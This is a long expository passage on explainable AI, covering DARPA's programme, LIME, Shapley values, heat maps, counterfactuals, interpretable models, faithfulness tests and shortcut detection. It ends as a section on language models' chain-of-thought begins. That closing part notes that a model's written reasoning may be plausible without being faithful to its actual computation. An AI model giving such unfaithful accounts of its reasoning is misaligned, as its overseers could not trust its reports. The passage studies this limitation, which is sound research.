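Researchers adapted the after-action review, a US Army procedure from the 1970s, to change how people used explanations. Users first predict what should happen, then watch, then describe what happened and why. In a test with ten reasoning flaws to find, people who followed this procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without it. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Much of an explanation's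 value may therefore depend on how actively people use it. The procedure takes time, which someone reviewing a recorded game has but a busy doctor may not.

### The managers' retrospective

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them, and 10,800 worked unsupervised. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems, but the managers decided that a variety of tasks would teach them more. The variety makes it harder to rank the methods, because a difference between two studies may come from the task or the participants.

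Turek lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were also more helpful when the AI was wrong. This last finding would be the most valuable because it suggests less overreliance, but Turek states it in one line without figures.

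Gunning and his co-authors conclude that there is no universal solution. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They also report that a computational model of explanation proved "a bridge too far". DARPA had wanted software that could predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, but the psychology team could produce only descriptive models, such as its diagram of the process. Without such predictions, a developer has to test each new kind of explanation on the people who will use it. Gunning and his co-authors also say that effectiveness remains difficult to measure, and they call for measures that developers understand and can easily apply.

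*Advisable Learning for Self Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation to Action Rules* (Kim, 2020) offers evidence that users trust a system more when it can take advice. The study used a simulated car that failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking. The car failed less often when people told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty judges rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose slightly when they saw the car's explanations and significantly when they saw it respond to advice.

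But the judges who saw the car take advice also saw it drive better, so they may have rated it higher for its driving. If so, we can learn little from their ratings about the effect of advice itself. The judges also only rated the car and never had to decide when to let it drive and when to take over.

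## How explanations of a learned model are produced

Engineers can use a separate procedure to produce a post hoc explanation of a neural network's output, or they can train an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Post hoc methods are more common, and different methods answer different questions. A loan applicant, for example, might want to know which facts counted most against her, what she would have to change to get the loan, or which earlier applicants she resembles.

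### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates which parts of an input counted for or against a label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still follow a simple pattern near a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. LIME needs only the input and a way to run the model, so it works with any classifier.

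1. LIME splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. To remove a patch, it paints it grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the score for the label.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher if the copy is closer to the original.
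5. It fits a linear model, which predicts the score by adding up one number for each part that is still present.

The user sees the parts with the largest numbers, perhaps as a short list of words with bars for and against the label. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the original model's score for a copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's prediction of that score, and *w*(*z*) is the copy's weight. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits the explanation to a chosen number of parts.

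Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test posts. For one post, LIME showed that the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A version trained without many such words was less accurate on the test posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on web pages about religion, at 69.0% compared with the original's 57.3%.

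One test of LIME used a deliberately bad classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. After seeing ten of its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning mentioned snow as a possible cause. After seeing LIME's explanations as well, 25 did.

LIME can make an error look reasonable. Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that this kind of explanation increases trust even when the label is wrong, because it shows that the network isn't acting unreasonably. The mistake may be reasonable, but both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the explanation doesn't help a user notice it.

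LIME can explain an output only in terms of the parts it removes. If a network labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, greying out patches won't reveal that the colour matters, since no particular patch is responsible.

### Shapley values: dividing up a score

A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's score for one case and its average score. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into SHAP, a set of methods for explaining learned models.

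Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.90. The score would be 0.50 with neither her income nor her debt known, 0.60 with only her income known, and 0.70 with only her debt known. How much each feature adds depends on which one we reveal first, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across the possible orders.

| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
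|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The bank can tell the applicant that her income raised her score by 0.15 and her debt raised it by 0.25. Together with the starting score of 0.50, these add up to exactly 0.90. For any number of features *M*, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

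The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In the loan example, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that has three desirable properties. The shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty, so software often estimates the shares from a sample. One way is to use LIME's regression with particular weights and no penalty for complexity, which Lundberg and Lee prove gives Shapley values.

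### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Most models need a value for every feature, so to calculate a score when only income is known, the software has to fill in a value for debt. For marginal (or interventional) Shapley values, it averages the model's score over the debts of all applicants. For conditional (or observational) Shapley values, it averages only over the debts of applicants with the same income.

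The marginal and conditional versions can give very different explanations. Suppose a model uses only debt, and scores high debt at 0.80 and low debt at 0.20. Half the applicants have high debt, and the same half have low incomes. For one of them, the marginal version gives debt a share of 0.30 and income nothing. In the conditional version, her income reveals her debt, so debt and income each get 0.15. If she read the conditional explanation, she might try to earn more, which wouldn't change her score unless her debt fell too.

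Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Crediting an unused feature can be useful, for example to find out whether a model indirectly depends on a characteristic its developers excluded.

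They conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. On records from a lending website, they took each applicant's most important features and set them to the average. This lowered the predicted risk far more when they chose the features by marginal values than by conditional values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model, while a biologist uses a model to learn about the genes.

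The problem with the marginal version is that it may combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's thirty years of employment and run the model on a person who couldn't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, notes that some researchers recommend the marginal version for almost all uses, while others prefer the conditional version for managing risk. It can be unclear to users which version their software calculates. *shapr* (2025) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but that their estimation method calculates the marginal version.

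### Heat maps

For image classifiers, the most common explanation is a heat map of the areas that most affected a label's score. Many heat maps use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Goodfellow and his co-authors used nearly the same calculation to make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

Maps of raw gradients are often speckled and hard to read. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients fades the picture in from a starting image, often plain black, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value from the starting image to the picture, so the results add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial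 Intelligence* (2026) uses 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients.

The starting image can affect the explanation. If it is black, pixels that are also black in the picture get no credit. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the explanation could leave out the area that shows a collapsed lung.

Grad-CAM highlights larger regions of an image. A network's convolutional layers detect visual patterns, and the last of these layers produces a grid for each pattern showing where it appears. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern contributes to the label, weights each grid by that estimate, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image. Each grid may have only 7 × 7 cells, so the final map is blurry. It might show a radiologist that the network's result depended on the upper left of an X-ray, but not what the network detected there.

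### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for the closest input that gets a different decision. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and it can check the explanation by running the model on the altered application.

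It is hard to decide which counterfactual is closest. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are rarely on comparable scales. It is unclear, for example, whether £15,000 more income is a larger change than £5,000 less debt or two more years in a job. The smallest change is also not always useful, because it may be one the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account what each person can change.

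For images, the closest counterfactual may mean nothing to a person. The altered panda image that a model classified as a gibbon is an accurate counterfactual, but people cannot see the change. Counterfactuals also describe only the model. A higher income on a loan application may change the model's decision even if income has no effect on whether people repay.

### Similar training examples

An explanation can also consist of training cases that resemble the new one, along with their labels. A dermatologist might see a photograph of her patient's mole next to the five most similar moles in the training data, four of which were harmless. Software can find these moles by comparing the numbers that a network computes internally for each picture. The dermatologist can then judge from her own knowledge whether the comparison makes sense.

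*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as the standard case of explanation by example. It labels a new case with the most common label among the closest training cases, so those cases are the basis of the output. For an ordinary neural network, the nearest training examples show only which cases the network represents similarly. Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating how the output would change if a particular example had been left out of the training data.

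### Interpretable models

Here is a complete learned model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found a list of rules in records from Broward County, Florida. The list looks like something an expert would have written for MYCIN. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

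A scoring system is similarly easy to follow. One produced by the program RiskSLIM uses five items, each worth one point or minus one, to predict arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50.0% risk, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

The three-rule list comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that decisions with serious consequences should use models like this one instead of post hoc explanations of a black box, a model whose calculation people can't follow or aren't allowed to see.

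Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely right, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. The explanation may also rely on different features from the model. For example, ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest. The simple model included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

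This argument applies best to methods like LIME that imitate the model. A counterfactual makes only one claim about the model, and that claim can be exactly true. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people take account of facts the model lacks. For example, COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime as an input, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who read the three-rule list would notice the omission immediately.

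She also argues that complicated models lead users to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, almost three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. The three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. But experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short list can match a long secret formula, but not that it can match the best learned model.

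Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Her team instead entered an interpretable model, which did as well as the black boxes. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable models helped the researchers find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

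She argues on theoretical grounds that when a large and varied collection of models fits the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This may well be true of data in tables. But D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image networks were also about equally accurate, and none was simple, so having many good models doesn't guarantee a simple one.

Later comparisons mostly support her view for data in tables. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven generalised additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Generalised additive models fit a curve for each feature that shows how many points each value adds, then sum the points. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*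 (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate.

The loss can be larger on some datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for two simple models, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give each class equal weight. XGBoost beat the better of the simple models by less than 0.05 on five datasets, but by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two. The XNNTab model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven.

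Part of the difference comes from how features combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse where the effect of one feature depends on several others. This happens in the earlier example of 100 people with two yes-or-no features, where a model that adds up the features gets some people wrong but a decision tree with three questions gets all 100 right.

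Developers can't easily tell in advance which interpretable model will work best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods' ranking was fairly stable for predicting numbers, but changed from one dataset to the next for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that search for the shortest possible model also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts such drawbacks when the stakes are high, because a flawed model would be worse. She proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

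### Images and language

The case for interpretable models is weaker for images, because a short rule about pixels doesn't make sense the way a short rule about age does. Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One of them labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow based on how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those of particular sparrows in the training data. According to Rudin, such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from. But nobody can follow how the network calculates similarity, so a user can see which two patches matched but not whether they matched because of the feathers or the lighting.

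Language is harder still to model interpretably, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it, whereas a person's age means the same thing in every row of a table. Written rules for answering open questions would also be brittle in the way expert systems are, but on a far larger scale. People who use language models therefore have no realistic alternative at present that is both fully interpretable and similarly capable.

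### What people use and recommend

Post hoc methods dominate in practice. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that the most common methods were SHAP, used in 17 studies, and Grad-CAM, used in 7. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists in language processing, of whom 8 had used SHAP, 7 LIME and 6 gradient-based methods. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that research on the disease mainly uses SHAP and LIME for tabular data and Grad-CAM for brain scans. Some studies use several methods at once, such as *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a network that detects malaria.

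Recommendations often differ from this practice. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models* agrees with Rudin on high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, and Kruschel and colleagues recommend additive models. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, focus on deep networks and language models, for which these alternatives are mostly unavailable. They recommend that developers stop relying on post hoc explanations to build users' trust and that qualified experts check outputs against established knowledge and real results. They would keep analysis of a model's workings as a technical tool for the people who build and study it.

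## Whether such explanations are true of the model, and what they leave out

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of why a model produced an output leaves open whether the output is correct. A loan applicant who learns that her income counted against her still doesn't know whether the bank's model is right about her, because the explanation doesn't address whether she would repay the loan. Users need knowledge of their own to judge whether an output is correct. A radiologist who sees from a heat map that a network relied on a chest drain can discount the result because she knows that a drain is a treatment, but a patient looking at the same heat map may not recognise the drain.

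Heat maps can leave out so much that a correct label and an absurd one get nearly the same map. Rudin prints a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever label is being explained. Rudin objects that researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, which makes it look as if the network chose the label for good reasons.

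*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), points out that a map can highlight the T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat, without showing whether the network responded to the bump's height, shape or timing. A cardiologist might well assume that the network used the one she would have used herself.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

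An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible, meaning convincing to people, and vice versa. When LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them, the explanation was useful because it was faithful and sounded wrong. A saliency map that neatly outlines the animal looks convincing whether or not the network used the animal's shape, so people are unlikely to question it.

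People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the faithfulness of heat maps by destroying what a network had learned. If a map describes that learning, it should change when the learning is gone. They replaced the learned numbers in trained networks, including Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until the whole network was random. At each stage they produced new maps for the same pictures and compared them with the originals.

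Raw gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

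A viewer could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, because the method multiplies each gradient by a pixel value, which keeps the picture visible even when the gradients are noise. But the maps lost the information about which pixels counted for the label and which against it almost as soon as the randomisation began. The rank correlation between old and new maps, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, fell to about zero.

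In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures. For handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

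*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the tests have a weakness too, because their results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from a random network's. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did ordinary gradients.

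So a method that fails on one kind of picture may be informative on another. The original result still means that a map clearly outlining a bird is no evidence that the network learned anything about birds. Passing the sanity check is also weak evidence that a map describes the model correctly, because it shows only that the map depends on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* concedes that we generally don't know what the correct map would look like.

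### When methods disagree about the same output

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same refused loan. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. He would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The prediction was the same in both cases, so he was judging whether it was right by how plausible the explanation seemed.

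Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between pairs of explanation methods, using six methods in all. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked those facts in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorts news stories by topic. When each method listed the 11 most important words, most pairs had fewer than a tenth of the words in the same position.

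For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the parts they scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values), which score patches of a picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. Consider a model that adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each open loan. For an applicant with one missed payment and five loans, the gradient method ranks missed payments first, because one more would add 3 points and one more loan only 1. A method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value ranks loans first, because they contributed 5 of her 8 points. Both rankings are true of the model. Krishna and colleagues found a similar division among the six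 methods. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but plain gradients and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly.

A user who doesn't know which question each explanation method answers can't choose sensibly between methods. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

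*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement is evidence that the explanations are true only if the methods could have disagreed, and here the developers have trained the model to reduce disagreement.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. The electrocardiogram networks in *Signal or noise?* all performed well and differed only in their random seeds, but their explanation maps had an average pairwise correlation of 0.52. Each map may have been faithful to its own network, since equally accurate networks can learn different things. If so, the maps are a poor guide to which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

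*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. When two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely more on the first and an equally good model more on the second. A ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

### Measuring faithfulness

The most common way to measure faithfulness is to remove or scramble the features an explanation ranks highest and see how much worse the model does. If accuracy barely falls, those features can't have mattered much. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) accept that this sounds sensible but argue that an explanation can pass this test and still lead people to the wrong conclusion.

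The argument concerns suppressor variables, features that don't predict the answer on their own but help a model use other features. Take a disease that is equally common at every age and raises blood pressure by 20 points. Suppose normal blood pressure is 110 at age 30 and 130 at age 70. A reading of 130 then means a 30-year-old is ill and a 70-year-old is healthy. A good model needs to use a patient's age, even though age alone doesn't predict who has the disease.

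LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all give credit to such a feature. The credit is faithful to the model, and accuracy falls if we remove age. But a doctor who knows that the disease strikes all ages equally may see "age" near the top of the list and reject a sound model. The same problem can arise with a protected characteristic. The weight a hiring model gives to an applicant's sex may discriminate, or it may remove an effect of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues add that interpretable models don't avoid this problem, because a person can follow every step of a linear model and still misunderstand why it gives weight to age.

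The measures also rank explanation methods inconsistently, according to Haufe and colleagues, so the developer of a new method could pick the measure on which it does best. People who want to mislead can do so even more easily, by manipulating explanation methods to produce almost any explanation.

Haufe and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and checking methods on data where researchers know the answer because they built it in, such as brain scans with artificial lesions. On tests like these, methods that relate each feature separately to the model's output have done better than standard methods, and in simple cases they correctly give suppressors no credit. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data can't reproduce everything about real data, so passing such tests is limited evidence for a method, though failing them is a good reason to distrust it.

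### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use Shapley values to answer questions such as "Would earning more lower my risk score?" and "Does the score depend on this watermark?" *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to do better than guessing on such questions.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the features' shares must add up to the difference between the model's score for the case being explained and its score for a comparison case, or its average score over several comparison cases. Second, if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's share must depend only on its own curve. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them.

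A model with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two banks score risk from income alone. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.60, and both have an average score of 0.50. Since income is the only feature, the explanation attributes the whole difference of 0.10 to it in both models. But around £30,000, one bank's score may fall with income while the other's rises, as long as their scores for much richer and poorer applicants bring both averages to 0.50. An applicant who sees "income: +0.10" can't tell whether earning more would raise or lower her score.

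Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any share and any two kinds of behaviour near the case. They make three main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case, or at least take more than a few values.
- Some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the case and follow different straight lines further away.

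Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the third assumption, but linear models don't, and for them SHAP does give the right answer.

The conclusion applies to any rule for reading an answer from the shares. Like a medical test, such a rule has a sensitivity and a specificity. Their worst-case values add up to at most 100%, the same total as tossing a coin.

Real networks might never behave like the pairs in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results matter less for users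 because the researchers tested single pixels, while people who read heat maps look at whole regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that the questions are unanswerable. They recommend stating the question exactly and then answering it by running the model many times. To find out whether the score depends on one feature, a developer can move that feature to *n* random values near the original and check whether the score ever changes by more than ε. The chance of detecting a dependence is at least

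1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature can move, and *L* is a limit on how steeply the score can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs detect a dependence at least 92% of the time, and the test never reports one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate of over 90%. A computer can easily do that many, but a person has to suspect that the watermark matters before they can test for it.

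*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if knowing it along with the model's output leaves a simpler set of possible models than knowing the output alone. If the model could be any smooth function, its gradient at one point isn't informative, because it doesn't limit how the function behaves a short distance away. Counterfactuals aren't informative about such functions either, and SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

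The explanations become informative if the developer can also guarantee, for example, that the score changes slowly, the tree is shallow, or the explanation holds for all similar cases. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such guarantees could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But their standard is demanding. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan has learned something true and useful, even if she learns almost nothing about the rest of the model.

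### Faults that developers have found

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to look for faults in a model. In a case Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records, because the hospital treated these patients as emergencies and gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some asthmatic patients. People found the fault because they could read what the model had learned, so the case supports interpretable models more than post hoc explanations.

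A post hoc method did find the fault in another well-known case, an image classifier studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes their tool, SpRAy, which produces heat maps for many pictures and groups similar maps together. Each group may represent a different strategy used by the classifier, so a group of maps that all highlight a corner would stand out. Researchers call models that rely on such irrelevant cues Clever Hans models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

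Similar methods work for sound. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes collected the moments in many recordings that counted most towards a label and looked for recurring sounds. They discovered that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause (*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, 2026).

Explanations can also help repair models. Delzer and Bender compared several ways to correct image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets in which the shortcut almost always accompanied the label. The methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates altered pictures that would change the classifier's output and adds them to the training data.

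These developers examined many explanations together, knew which features ought to matter, and could retrain the model afterwards. A user has to decide whether a single output is right, and usually can't change the model. Even if a heat map highlights a copyright tag, the label "horse" may be correct, because most of the tagged pictures in the training data showed horses. The map gives her a reason to check the label, but she has to do that by looking at the picture herself.

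### Faults that nobody suspected

Many demonstrations of explanation methods involve a fault the researchers planted or already knew about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every picture with a particular label. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it switch to that label more than 85% of the time.

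Heat maps could reveal a network's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew the signal and tested pictures that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it, and for those pictures, the explanations of faulty and sound networks were too similar to show which networks were faulty. Heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for networks that didn't rely on it.

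The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible false signals. No type of explanation helped the uninformed group detect the fault. Only one type helped the informed group, and only when the signal was visible. This type measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

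*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. It measures how much explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound ones. A measurable difference means the explanations contain some evidence of the fault, but a user with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

SpRAy offers a way around this by comparing a model's explanations with each other. But Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly when the shortcut was a complex feature or when very few pictures lacked the shortcut. The second condition is especially unfortunate because those few pictures are the most likely to expose the fault.

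An explanation can also include the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace an output back to particular regions of particular training pictures. They found shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps had missed, as well as training pictures that had caused wrong labels.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for shortcuts in a network's internal numbers. These programs break the numbers down into simpler components that a person may be able to interpret. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise when the shortcut is simple and the data are scarce or corrupted, but they often find nothing useful when the inputs are unlike the training data.

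## What language models' accounts of their own reasoning show

A language model needs no separate procedure to explain an answer because it can write out reasons, as Launchbury hoped a system would. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers first encouraged this because models solve more problems when they work in steps. The text resembles the trace that MYCIN printed when a physician typed WHY.

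MYCIN generated its trace from the rules it was running, but a language model's explanation has no comparable link to the computation behind its answer. The model generates the explanation like any other text, one token at a time, so the explanation may be plausible without being faithful to that computation.

### Planting a hint

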